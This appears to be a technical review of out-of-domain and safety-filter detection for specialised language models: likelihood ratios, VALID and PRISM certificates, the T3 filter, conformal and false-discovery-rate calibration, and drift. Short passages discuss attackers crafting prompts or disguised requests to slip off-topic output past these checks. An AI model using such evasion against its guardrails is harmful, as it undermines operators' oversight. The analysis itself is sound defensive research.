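Length and rare words lower a text's probability under both models, so the ratio cancels much of their effect. The ratio mainly reflects how fine-tuning changed the text's probability. It is low for texts that fine-tuning made more probable and higher for the rest.

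Suppose an eye-clinic specialist and its base model give these invented probabilities to "The retina looks detached":

| Token | Base model | Specialist | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| retina | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| looks | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| detached | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Whole text | 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0025 |

The base model might give "The film looks dated" a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and the specialist 2 × 10⁻⁸, a base-to-specialist ratio of 10. A text made of three sentences like the first eye sentence gets a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ from the specialist, far below that of the film sentence, so raw likelihood would rank the eye text as more novel. The ratio for the eye text is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, which correctly ranks it as less novel.

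The Neyman–Pearson lemma also supports using the ratio. If the true in-domain and out-of-domain distributions were known, a threshold on their ratio would detect at least as much out-of-domain text as any other test with the same false-alarm rate. Here the specialist stands in for the in-domain distribution, and the base model stands in for the distribution of everything else people write.

That second assumption can fail, as Zhang and colleagues found when they fine-tuned Llama 2 on legitimate messages only and used it to detect spam. On the Enron emails, the ratio's AUROC was 0.99, against 0.72 for raw likelihood. But on text messages, the ratio's was 0.87, against 0.96 for raw likelihood. They point out that spammers deliberately misspell words to get past filters. Both models give such text a low probability, so dividing one probability by the other removes a useful signal.

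### Results on whole texts

With newsgroup posts as the in-domain data, the ratio from Llama 2 reached an AUROC of 1.000 and an FPR@95 of at most 0.1% against film reviews, sentence pairs and news. But Mahalanobis distance on unmodified RoBERTa, a far smaller model, did almost as well in tests by Uppaal and colleagues. Far-domain detection alone is therefore a weak reason to run two large models.

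The near-domain tests used requests to digital assistants. The last column shows the Mahalanobis method of Podolskiy and colleagues, which also used intent labels.

| Dataset | Raw likelihood, AUROC | Ratio, AUROC | Ratio, FPR@95 | Mahalanobis with labels, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 2.3% | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 2.9% | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 38.4% | 0.982 |

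On ROSTD and SNIPS, the ratio's FPR@95 is below 5%, so a threshold that allows 5% false alarms would catch at least 95% of the out-of-domain requests. CLINC150 is much harder for the ratio, and the 13B model did no better on it than the 7B model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the labelled method benefits from the dataset's 150 intents. The sparse-autoencoder score beat the ratio only on news categories.

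### Questions to real specialists

In these tests, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the in-domain texts themselves. They also tested three existing Llama 2 specialists: MetaMath, law-chat and medicine-chat. Questions are often too short to be informative, so they had the specialist write an answer and compared four ratios:

- the question alone, S_q
- the answer alone, S_a
- the question and answer together, S_{q,a}
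- the answer given the question, S_{a|q}, which equals S_{q,a}/S_q

The table gives AUROCs for the 7B specialists. BoolQ contains yes/no questions, and PIQA is about everyday physical tasks.

| In-domain | Out-of-domain | Question | Answer | Both | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | BoolQ | 0.054 | 0.505 | 0.480 | 0.716 |
| GSM8K (maths) | PIQA | 0.976 | 0.961 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
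| MATH (maths) | BoolQ | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.751 |
| MATH (maths) | PIQA | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| CaseHOLD (law) | BoolQ | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.269 | 0.131 |
| CaseHOLD (law) | PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.854 | 0.005 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | BoolQ | 0.927 | 0.801 | 0.907 | 0.352 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | PIQA | 1.000 | 0.861 | 1.000 | 0.247 |

Zhang and colleagues' full results don't support their conclusion that the answer alone is consistently the best choice. The answer given the question did better than the answer alone in every maths test, and the question alone had a higher AUROC in every medical test. The answer alone is the safest choice because it never fell far below chance, while each of the others did in at least one field. An operator without off-topic examples could not know which ratio suits a new specialist.

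The training objective may explain why detection from the question alone works so badly for MetaMath. Fine-tuning raised the probability of worked solutions, not of the questions before them, so maths questions may not have become more probable. A team could test this by fine-tuning a separate copy of the base model on users' questions and using that copy only for detection.

Scoring the answer can also fail, by making an out-of-domain question look in-domain. The base model would probably give MetaMath's answer about nuclear power plants a low probability, and MetaMath itself a high one, because the answer follows the pattern of its training solutions. The ratio would then be low, as it is for in-domain questions. The more closely a specialist's answers to unrelated questions follow its training style, the harder those questions are to detect this way.

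### The cost of running two models

The ratio for the question takes one pass through each model, before the specialist writes anything. The other three ratios need a complete answer, which the base model then reads in a single pass. For the ratio that scores the answer alone, the specialist must also reread its answer without the question.

Zhang and colleagues don't report running times. A model reads a text much faster than it writes one, because it can process all the tokens at once, so computing the ratio should take far less time than generating the 18 extra answers that dropout tolerance can need. The memory needed for the second model is a larger burden, unless the specialist uses unmerged LoRA matrices. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the ratio to choose which model should answer, so the base model could also handle the off-topic questions.

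### Calibrating the ratio

The conformal procedure works for the ratio without any change. The team computes

$$s(x) = \ln p_{\text{base}}(x) - \ln p_{\text{specialist}}(x)$$

for n held-out in-domain questions and ranks each new question's score among them. The film sentence above has s = ln 10, or about 2.30. If 1 of 99 calibration questions scores at least that high, p = 0.02 and the detector flags the sentence at ε = 0.05.

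As with any score computed from the specialist, the calibration questions must not come from the fine-tuning data. For ratios that score an answer, the specialist must also generate the calibration answers itself, with the same settings as in live use, because reference answers from a dataset would not be exchangeable with its own.

Question length still affects the score a little, because the score is a sum over tokens. Long in-domain questions tend to have strongly negative scores, while short ones stay near zero. Short questions would then cause most of the false alarms, so they may need their own calibration set.

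### VALID: a bound on each off-topic answer

Emde and colleagues use a similar ratio to get a different guarantee. In their algorithm, VALID, a general model L writes an answer y to a prompt x. A small guide model G, which the developers train from scratch on in-domain text alone, then gives the answer a probability without reading the prompt. The system returns the answer only if

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$$

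where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k is a threshold. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in total, and then the system declines. The probability M(y | x) that the whole system returns y satisfies

$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN}\, T\, G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

To prove the bound, first suppose y fails the test for a given prompt x. Then the system never returns it. If y passes, L(y | x) is at most 2^{kN}G(y), and so is the chance of returning y in any one attempt. Over T attempts, the chance of returning y is therefore at most T·2^{kN}G(y). This bound doesn't depend on x, so no adversarial prompt can raise it.

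Emde and colleagues give an example in which L assigns 0.1 to each token of an answer, while G assigns 0.05 per token to an in-domain answer and 0.01 to an off-topic one. With k = 2, the limit is 2² = 4 per token, so the in-domain answer passes with a ratio of 2 and the off-topic answer fails with a ratio of 10. An attacker could look for a prompt that lowers L's probability to 0.04 per token, which would let the off-topic answer pass. But if that answer is ten tokens long, L would then write it with a probability of only 0.04¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴, which is also the bound for T = 1.

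The bound covers each exact answer separately. It does not cover the total probability of answering off-topic, because there are astronomically many off-topic answers and their bounds can add up to more than 1. Emde and colleagues therefore report the largest bound in a finite set of off-topic test answers, and call this a domain certificate at level ε. (This ε is not the conformal false-alarm level.)

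They suggest ε ≈ 10⁻⁹ for a service that receives 10 requests per second and can tolerate one response from the test set per year. That is about 315 million requests a year, so each test answer would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average. For a set of 1,000 answers, however, the certificate would still allow up to about 315 appearances a year.

A conformal bound limits how often, on average, the system rejects in-domain questions, assuming no attacker. VALID's bound applies to outputs, holds for any prompt and doesn't require exchangeability, but it doesn't limit how many good answers the system rejects. In VALID's medical test, with Llama-3-8B as the general model, a certificate at 10⁻⁵ meant rejecting 15% of in-domain answers. The share of PubMedQA questions that the system answered correctly without rejecting the answer fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, and to 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰.

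A team could have both guarantees by setting k through conformal calibration on held-out in-domain questions, with the log ratio per token as the score, because VALID's theorem holds for any k. With T = 1, the system would reject at most 5% of in-domain answers on average, and the team could compute the certificate from that k. More attempts would reduce the rejections further but multiply the bound by T.

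The guide model does not use the prompt, and changing the threshold does not fix this weakness. For example, "Once a year" can pass as a tax adviser's answer even when the user asked how often to shower.

### PRISM: a guide model with more knowledge

A guide model trained from scratch learns little beyond its in-domain examples. *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a pretrained Llama model with 1 billion weights. Its method, PRISM, fine-tunes the guide on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 answers on other subjects. One version, PRISM-GA, raises the probability the guide assigns to medical answers and lowers the probability it assigns to the others. Another, PRISM-BC, turns the guide into a classifier that separates the two.

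The table shows PubMedQA accuracy under a certificate. Without one, accuracy was 73.4% in the original VALID paper and 72.5% in the PRISM paper.

| System | ε = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| VALID, original paper | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, retested for PRISM | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The PRISM paper doesn't explain why the two VALID results differ so much, but the off-topic test answers are a likely reason. The original test used only short answers from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, while PRISM's data also include chatbot conversations. The certificate depends on the largest bound in the set, so a single difficult answer can require a much stricter threshold. PRISM-GA's advantage disappears when it is compared with the original VALID result, so the choice of test set matters at least as much as the choice of guide.

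PRISM-BC's result needs even more caution. The proof of the bound doesn't require G(y) to be a probability, so G(y) can be any positive score, including one from a classifier. But any filter that rejects an answer for every prompt gives that answer a probability of zero. A very small ε may therefore show only that the classifier recognised every answer in the test set, which is little evidence about off-topic answers outside it.

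Separate evidence suggests that PRISM-BC generalises. On real chatbot conversations from two sources it had not trained on, its AUROC was at least 0.998, compared with 0.970 and 0.993 for the original VALID guide. It also rejected all 100 maths problems rewritten as medical stories and no medical answers, whereas VALID rejected 86% of the problems and 17% of the medical answers.

PRISM-BC's false-alarm rate depends on where the answers came from. It rejected 0.1% of medical answers taken from the dataset but 8.6% of those generated by Llama. About a third of its off-topic training answers also came from Llama models, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise their style. PRISM-GA rejected only 3.1% of the Llama-generated medical answers. The PubMedQA scores in the table use the dataset's answers, so they may be too favourable to PRISM-BC. Calibrating on answers from the deployed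 model would at least control the false-alarm rate.

### Learning only from acceptable text

PRISM-BC needs off-topic examples, as does any filter trained on labels. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, argue that a safety filter should instead learn what acceptable text looks like and flag everything else. Their detector, T3, trains on about 40,000 harmless instructions to chatbots. It uses three external text encoders to turn each prompt into vectors, rather than reading the activations of the model it protects. T3 then measures the prompt's position relative to the safe examples and their nearest neighbours, and a one-class support vector machine or a mixture of normal distributions combines these measurements into a score.

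The table compares T3's FPR@95 with that of classifiers fine-tuned on labelled harmful and harmless text, such as DuoGuard and PolyGuard, and that of Perspective API, a commercial toxicity service.

| Detector | OffensEval | Civil Comments | OR-Bench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3, one-class machine | 2.0% | 17.2% | 25.2% | 87.6% |
| DuoGuard | 75.2% | 67.4% | 43.5% | 78.1% |
| PolyGuard | 53.2% | 54.5% | 53.2% | 87.1% |
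| Perspective API | 51.7% | 14.1% | not reported | 73.8% |

Ganguly and colleagues emphasise the gap between 2.0% and 75.2% on OffensEval, a set of offensive social-media posts, and call DuoGuard the best competing method. However, Perspective API did better than DuoGuard on OffensEval, and slightly better than T3 on Civil Comments.

The paper's percentages also don't seem to match its definition of FPR@95 as a share of the safe prompts, which is the usual definition. In a test with 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts, the reported rate was 4.35%. That is 2 out of 46, and no whole number out of 250 gives it. The figures therefore appear to be the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector flags 5% of safe ones. If so, T3 misses 2.0% of the OffensEval posts at the same false-alarm rate as a conformal detector with ε = 0.05.

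Even then, the result may have little to do with harmfulness, because the safe texts are instructions to a chatbot and the OffensEval texts are social-media posts. A detector could score well by separating posts from instructions, without recognising anything offensive. A classifier trained to find harm doesn't benefit from this difference in format. Testing T3 on harmless posts would show how much of its advantage comes from the format.

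T3 does much worse when the safe and harmful texts look alike. On OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, Llama Guard, another trained classifier, had a rate of 14.8%, while T3's was 25.2%. On XSTest, T3's AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.84 for DuoGuard. When Ganguly and colleagues tested methods on acceptable and rejected chatbot replies that often differed by only a few words, no method did much better than chance.

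The OffensEval result also depends on the setup. Two of T3's four measurements compare each prompt with the others in the test batch. Offensive posts are easier to spot in a batch full of similar ones, but a live service may receive only one among many ordinary requests. Without these two measurements, FPR@95 rose from about 1–2% to 20–35% in a separate experiment. With larger encoders, it was between 28% and 41% on OffensEval. The two measurements also complicate calibration because they depend on the rest of the batch. The team would have to score the calibration prompts in the same way or leave these measurements out.

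Because the detector uses external encoders, it works with a model whose activations are unavailable, and retraining the specialist doesn't change the detector's scores. Checking a batch of 8 to 64 answers took about 60 to 156 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H200 graphics card. However, the evidence for off-topic questions is thin. Ganguly and colleagues report that nearly every method could separate mathematics from philosophy, literature or cooking, but they give no detailed results, and these are all far-domain subjects.

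### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these four papers includes a conformally calibrated detector, and the conformal studies did not compare their detectors with the methods in these papers. Gupta and colleagues compared dropout tolerance only with variants of itself. *SCOPE* compared its probe with distance, output and dropout scores, but not with a likelihood ratio, a guide model or a fine-tuned filter.

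The most useful missing test would apply the likelihood ratio to EYE-LLaMA and MentaLLaMA. Both are built on Llama 2, whose weights are public, so the test would need no further training. It would show whether dropout tolerance, which takes much more compute, detects anything that the ratio misses.

In a comparison with trained filters, as with probes, the off-topic test questions should cover subjects missing from the filter's training and have the same format as the in-domain ones. Calibrating every detector on the same questions at ε = 0.05 would then make their detection rates directly comparable. VALID and PRISM would need a separate column for the answers they let through, because they judge the answer rather than the question.

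## Using the test on live traffic: base rates, many requests and drift

A conformal test at ε = 0.05 flags at most 5% of in-domain requests on average, but most of its flags can still be wrong. Suppose an eye clinic's assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are out-of-domain, and the detector catches 80% of those. It flags 80 out-of-domain requests and, on average, up to 495 of the 9,900 in-domain ones. At that upper limit, about 14% of the 575 flags are correct.

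If π is the share of requests that are out-of-domain and d is the detection rate, then

$$\text{share of flags that are false} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,\varepsilon}{(1-\pi)\,\varepsilon + \pi d}$$

The table uses ε = 0.05, d = 0.8 and 10,000 requests.

| Out-of-domain requests | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 36% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 86% |
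| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 98% |

How much this matters depends on what the service does with flagged requests. If it passes them to a general model, 495 users get an answer from a different model and may not notice. If it declines them, it turns away one legitimate user in twenty, and the bound on the false-alarm rate is the right guarantee. But if a member of staff reads every flagged request, 86% of that person's time is wasted, and ε does not limit that share. Lowering ε to about 0.008 would make half the flags correct if the detection rate stayed at 80%, but the threshold would rise and the detection rate would fall.

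### Limiting the share of false flags

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false alarms among all flags, counting the share as zero when there are no flags. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which decides on a whole batch of requests together. It sorts the p-values of the m requests from smallest to largest and finds

$$k^* = \max\left\{k : p_{(k)} \le \frac{\alpha k}{m}\right\}$$

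where α is the target FDR. It then flags the k* requests with the smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

The rule compares the number of flagged requests with the number that chance could produce. Among m requests, at most about mt in-domain ones should have p-values of t or less. If k requests in total have p-values that low, the estimated share of false flags is mt/k. The rule uses the highest threshold t at which this estimate is at most α.

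Suppose α = 0.10 and a batch of 20 requests has p-values of 0.002, 0.006, 0.018, 0.019 and 0.040, with the other 15 above 0.10. At t = 0.019, chance would produce up to 0.38 flags on average and there are four, so the estimated share of false flags is 0.38/4, or 9.5%. This is below α, so the procedure flags all four. Including the request at 0.040 would raise the estimate to 0.8/5, or 16%, so the procedure does not flag it, although a single test at ε = 0.05 would.

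All the requests in a batch share one calibration set, so their p-values are not independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR, because the p-values have a form of positive dependence under which it is known to do so. With this dependence, a larger p-value for one in-domain request never makes large p-values for the others less likely.

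The procedure suits a daily review better than live decisions, because it needs the whole batch before it can flag anything. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that there are versions for requests arriving one at a time, but these are more conservative because they can't use later p-values.

### Why it takes a large calibration set

In a batch of 10,000 requests with α = 0.10, 999 calibration examples are too few to flag 80 out-of-domain requests and about 9 in-domain ones. Flagging these 89 requests requires a p-value threshold of 0.10 × 89/10,000, or 0.00089, but the smallest possible p-value with 999 examples is 0.001. The procedure can flag requests with that p-value only if at least 100 requests have it. If 80 out-of-domain requests score higher than every calibration example, about 10 in-domain requests will too, on average. That makes about 90, so the procedure usually flags nothing.

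In general, out-of-domain requests can be sure of triggering flags without help from in-domain ones only if

$$n + 1 \ge \frac{1}{\alpha\,\pi}$$

and even then each of them must score above the whole calibration set. At α = 0.10, this takes 999 examples when 1% of requests are out-of-domain and 9,999 when 0.1% are.

Hennhöfer and Preisach derived the limit this places on every possible detector. With 1,000 calibration examples, a batch of 1,000 and α = 0.10, a detector with a perfect score finds all the anomalies if the batch contains ten. If it contains five, the detector finds 3.1% of them on average. That average rises to 33% with 1,998 calibration examples and to 100% with 1,999.

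However, a large calibration set is not enough. They also tested three detectors on eight tabular datasets, using batches of 100 that each contained five anomalies. The table shows three of the datasets, each with the detector that had the highest AUROC on it. "Tail recall" is the share of anomalies that score above 99.5% of normal examples. The last three columns give the detection rate at different calibration set sizes.

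| Dataset | AUROC | Tail recall | 100 examples | 250 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.998 | 98% | 1% | 72% | 96% |
| Pendigits | 0.970 | 21% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Satellite | 0.867 | 42% | 0% | 10% | 34% |

With 100 calibration examples, no detector could do well. With 2,000, the Satellite detector found far more anomalies than the Pendigits detector, despite having a much lower AUROC. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples hardly changed any result, so by then only a better score would help. The exact rates may not carry over from tabular data to language models, but the limit set by the number of calibration examples applies to any score.

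Tied scores raise the smallest possible p-value further, which almost certainly rules out the published version of Gupta and colleagues' neuron-switching detector for this purpose.

Whether a request is flagged also depends on the other requests in its batch. In a simulation by Hennhöfer and Preisach that used a detector with an AUROC of 0.99, the procedure flagged a lone anomaly 75% of the time in a batch of 25 and 45% in a batch of 250, although the anomaly's p-value was the same in both. An operator could change the results by regrouping the requests, so the batches have to be fixed before anyone sees the p-values.

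The results here also depend on which examples happen to be drawn for the calibration set. In simulations with 1,000 calibration examples and 50 anomalies per batch of 1,000, the expected share of false flags exceeded the 10% target for 31% of calibration sets. The adjusted p-values of Bates and colleagues can hold it to the target for at least 90% of sets, but they cut the detection rate from 56% to 0.1%. With 5,000 calibration examples, the detection rate fell much less, from 61% to 48%.

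### Using the time of day and other side information

If out-of-domain requests tend to arrive at certain hours or through a certain channel, the detector can flag requests there more readily. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) does this by dividing each request's p-value by a weight that is larger where out-of-domain requests are more common. A weighted p-value no longer has its usual meaning, so the method needs another way to count false flags.

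It pairs each request with a "mirror" example known to be in-domain, and gives both the same weight. For an in-domain request, either member of the pair is equally likely to have the smaller value. The number of mirror examples that beat their partners therefore estimates the number of false flags. At a threshold t, the estimated share of false flags is

$$H(t) = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{mirror examples at or below } t \text{ that beat their request}\}}{\#\{\text{requests at or below } t \text{ that beat their mirror example}\}}$$

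If 60 requests and 2 mirror examples win at some threshold, the estimate is (2 + 1)/60, or 5%. Because of the added 1, the method flags either no requests or at least 1/α requests, which is 20 at a target of 5%.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on network traffic with 1,000 attacks among 8,000 to 26,000 harmless records, using the working hour as side information. The method found more attacks than the same type of classifier without the hourly weights, and the gain was largest when attacks were rare.

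The main drawback is that the mirror set must be as large as the batch. The eye clinic would need 10,000 known in-domain requests in addition to the calibration set. The paper's main theorem also requires in-domain requests to be exchangeable regardless of their side information. If patients write differently at night, the clinic should pair each night-time request with a night-time mirror example. A small clinic with that much labelled data might do better to improve the score first.

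### When live requests differ from the calibration set

Every guarantee so far requires in-domain requests to be exchangeable with the calibration examples. This condition fails if the calibration set comes from fine-tuning data that users' questions don't resemble, even if the specialist model never trained on the calibration examples.

Suppose the eye clinic calibrates on held-out data that are 90% exam-style questions and 10% patient messages. The threshold flags 3% of the exam questions and 23% of the patient messages, or 5% overall. In live use, 80% of in-domain requests are patient messages. The false-alarm rate rises to 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 23% = 19%, and the clinic gets 1,881 false alarms from 9,900 in-domain requests instead of 495.

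The same thing can happen gradually as new groups of users arrive, interest moves between topics, or people change how they phrase things. If in-domain scores are normally distributed and rise by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate of a 5% threshold becomes 13%. A rise of one standard deviation increases it to 26%. The false-alarm rate grows proportionally more at stricter thresholds. For example, the same one-standard-deviation rise increases a 0.1% rate to 1.8%, eighteen times the intended level. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure relies on very small p-values, so it is especially sensitive to this drift.

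Drift can also lower the scores. The false alarm rate then falls below ε, and the detector misses out-of-domain requests that it would have caught with a lower threshold.

The damage in practice depends on the size of the shift. On the tabular datasets of Hennhöfer and Preisach, mild shifts pushed the FDR clearly above its target in only 5 of 360 configurations. Under a stronger shift, the median FDR was about two and a half times the target. A language-model detector can be much more sensitive to shift than these results suggest, as Mahalanobis distance was to reworded banking questions.

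### Recalibrating on recent requests

The most direct remedy is to replace the calibration set with recent requests. This assumes that next week's in-domain requests will resemble last week's, and that someone can tell which recent requests were in-domain.

Recalibrating on requests the detector accepted saves the work of sorting them, but it raises the false-alarm rate because the highest-scoring in-domain requests are missing from the calibration set. A 5% threshold computed on the remaining 95% has a true false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Doing this again raises the rate to 14.3%, and it keeps rising with every update, even if users never change.

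A random sample of all requests, flagged or not, avoids this. If 1% of requests are out-of-domain, a reviewer has to read about 1,010 to find 999 that are in-domain. Skipping the review and calibrating on the whole sample does little harm at ε = 0.05. If 80% of the out-of-domain requests score above the new threshold, they account for 0.8 of the 5 percentage points of requests flagged, and the in-domain false-alarm rate falls to 4.2%. But at ε = 0.001, most of the highest calibration scores would come from out-of-domain requests, and the test would rarely flag new ones.

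An e-process can detect a rise in the flagging rate but not its cause. In-domain requests may have drifted, or people may be sending more off-topic ones. Only the first case calls for a new threshold, so someone has to read a sample of the flagged requests before recalibrating.

### Weighting the calibration examples

An operator with plenty of old calibration examples can reweight them instead of replacing them. Let w(x) be how many times more common an input like x is among current in-domain requests than in the calibration data. The weighted p-value is

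$$p_w(x) = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\,S_i \ge s(x)} w(X_i)}{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)}$$

where X₁, …, Xₙ are the calibration inputs. With equal weights, this is the ordinary p-value.

If the eye clinic has 1,000 calibration examples, each of its 100 patient messages gets a weight of 80%/10% = 8, and each of its 900 exam questions gets 20%/90%, or about 0.22. Of these, 23 patient messages and 27 exam questions score above the old threshold. Their combined weight is 190 out of 1,000, so a request scoring at that threshold now has a p-value of about 0.19 or 0.20 instead of 0.05, and the detector accepts it.

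The correction reduces the number of useful examples, commonly measured by the effective sample size, (∑w)²/∑w². Here it falls from 1,000 to about 155 because 100 patient messages carry most of the weight. A new patient message also can't have a p-value below 8/1,008, or about 0.008.

Weighting assumes that the calibration data contain every kind of request that now counts as in-domain. If the clinic starts offering a new treatment, weighting cannot make up for the missing questions about it. The proof also assumes that the weights are exact, but operators normally have to estimate them, usually with a classifier that separates old inputs from new ones.

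That estimate causes a problem in out-of-domain detection. A sample of live traffic contains both in-domain and off-topic requests, and the classifier easily recognises the off-topic ones as new, so it gives them very large weights. If an off-topic request has a weight of 100 and 999 calibration examples have an average weight of 1, its p-value is at least 100/1,099, or 0.09, however high its score, so the detector can't flag it at ε = 0.05. Hennhöfer and Preisach note that anomalies with unusually large weights would be harder to detect, though their simulations did not include this case.

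*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the new input's weight, w(x), with a constant λ, so one unusual prompt can't make its own p-value large. By default, λ is the largest weight in the calibration set. To get the calibration weights, the method turns prompts into vectors with a sentence encoder and trains a classifier to separate calibration prompts from a batch of new ones. Using λ weakens the guarantee, because the error rate can exceed its target by an amount that depends on how much the scores differ between the old and new prompts. An operator can't measure that difference without labels.

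The method produces sets of possible answers to multiple-choice questions and was not designed to flag inputs. Lin and colleagues tested 16 language models on 272 ordered pairs of subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on the other. Ordinary conformal sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, but for several models they fell short in more than half of the pairs. Weighting raised the median coverage for every model but made the answer sets slightly larger.

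Their experiments treat a switch from medicine to law as a shift to adapt to, but a detector for a specialised medical model should flag that switch, so an operator can't simply transfer the method. The operator would have to remove off-topic requests from the batch of new prompts before training the classifier, and by then would have much of the labelled sample needed to recalibrate directly.

Weighting can reduce detection even when it works as intended. On the tabular data with a mild shift, Hennhöfer and Preisach measured a median detection rate of 9.9% without weights, 8.1% with exact weights and 5.2% with estimated ones. The weighted results used a modified selection procedure, because ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg doesn't always control the FDR for weighted p-values. Lim (2026) proved this in *Almost Controlled* with a counterexample in which the FDR was 1.136 times its target. The counterexample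 required one weight to be 137 times another with only 80 calibration examples, so the excess is probably small when weights are moderate. Lim also gives a lower level at which Benjamini–Hochberg is safe to use.

Another option is to choose a score that changes less under a shift. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) build answer sets from a score that measures, layer by layer, how much the question reduces the model's uncertainty about its answer. They report the clearest gains when calibration and test questions came from different subjects, but they state that internal scores don't restore the formal guarantee under such a shift.

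### Comparing each request with similar ones

A long message may have a high novelty score just because it is long. Localised p-values address this by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the request in a chosen respect, such as length or time of day. The weight typically follows a bell curve, so it falls smoothly as examples become less similar.

*Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) introduced a valid localised p-value, which centres the curve on a random point near the request. Centring the curve on the request itself does not give a valid p-value. The random point makes the result partly random, and a narrow curve leaves few effective examples.

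Wu and colleagues instead rank the weighted value a second time, as described earlier for combining scores, and use the other requests in the batch to improve the estimate. They tested this on hourly bicycle rentals with artificial anomalies and a target FDR of 20%. With one of their two scores, the ordinary conformal method found 26% of the anomalies. The 2024 method found 39%, but its FDR was 24%. Their method found 57% with an FDR of 16%.

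This helps with uneven scores more than with drift. Their FDR theorem assumes that the chosen feature has the same distribution in the calibration data and in live in-domain traffic, so if that feature is message length, the theorem no longer applies when messages get longer over time. They report that the method tolerated some shifts in simulations. They also warn that this kind of weighting works poorly in many dimensions, so it suits length or hour better than a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

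A valid localised p-value also does not guarantee the right false-alarm rate at every length. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) distinguishes validity on average from adaptation to the local distribution. It shows that a p-value's error at a given input equals the coverage error of the matching prediction set, so bounds on one also apply to the other.

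### Calibrating each group separately

At the eye clinic, the false-alarm rate averaged 5% in the calibration data but was 23% for patients. Weighting for the new mix would bring the overall rate back to 5%, but the rate for patients could still be as high as 6.25% if the detector flagged no exam questions. A small group could have a much higher rate, as in the example of EYE-LLaMA's forum questions.

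Vovk's remedy, described earlier, is to give each group its own calibration set. As *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) explains, this requires exchangeability only within groups, and each group can have its own score. The remedy therefore also works when the mix of groups changes. If the clinic had calibrated patient messages and exam questions separately, both rates would have stayed at 5% or below when patient messages rose from 10% to 80% of the traffic, and the clinic would not have needed to estimate any weights.

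Calibrating each group separately takes more data, because every group needs its own full calibration set. Three channels, two languages and two length bands make 12 groups, which need 11,988 examples at 999 each. With only 99 each, every group has about a one in twenty chance of an actual false-alarm rate above 9%, so there is about a 46% chance that at least one of the 12 exceeds 9%.

An operator who samples in-domain requests at random needs about 50,000 of them to find 999 from a group that sends 2%. The operator can instead collect each group's examples separately, because the proof doesn't require the calibration set to have the same mix of groups as the traffic.

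With separate thresholds, reducing the patients' rate from 23% to 5% means raising their threshold, which also makes off-topic requests written in the same informal style harder to detect.

A clinic rarely knows a writer's first language or age when a request arrives, so it can't set a separate threshold for groups defined by these traits. It can still measure such a group's false-alarm rate in a survey or a test with volunteers. About 460 in-domain requests from the group are enough to estimate a rate near 5% to within two percentage points. If the rate is much higher, the clinic can add more of that group's requests to the data used to build the score, or send flagged requests to a general model instead of declining them.

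## Missed detections: near-domain and disguised requests

A detector can keep its false-alarm rate at 5% for every group of users and still miss most off-topic requests. Conformal calibration sets the threshold above nearly all in-domain scores, and any off-topic request that scores below it gets through. This happens most with near-domain requests, which resemble in-domain ones, and with disguised requests, which someone has reworded to look in-domain.

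### How detection falls as the scores overlap

Suppose novelty scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In-domain scores have a mean of 0 and out-of-domain scores have a mean of δ. At ε = 0.05 the threshold is 1.645, so

$$\text{detection rate} = \Phi(\delta - 1.645), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi(\delta/\sqrt{2})$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

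| Separation δ | AUROC | Detection at ε = 0.05 | Detection at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.998 | 99% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 91% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 64% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 26% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 13% | 3% |
| 0 | 0.500 | 5% | 1% |

The false-alarm guarantee holds equally well in every row. A larger calibration set would not help, because it only fixes the threshold more precisely.

Real scores can follow this pattern closely. Zhang and colleagues' likelihood ratio has an AUROC of 0.917 on CLINC150. Two normal distributions with that AUROC would give an FPR@95 of 38%, which matches the measured value. If the scores are close to normal throughout, a threshold at ε = 0.05 would miss about 38% of the off-topic requests.

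### No detector works against every alternative

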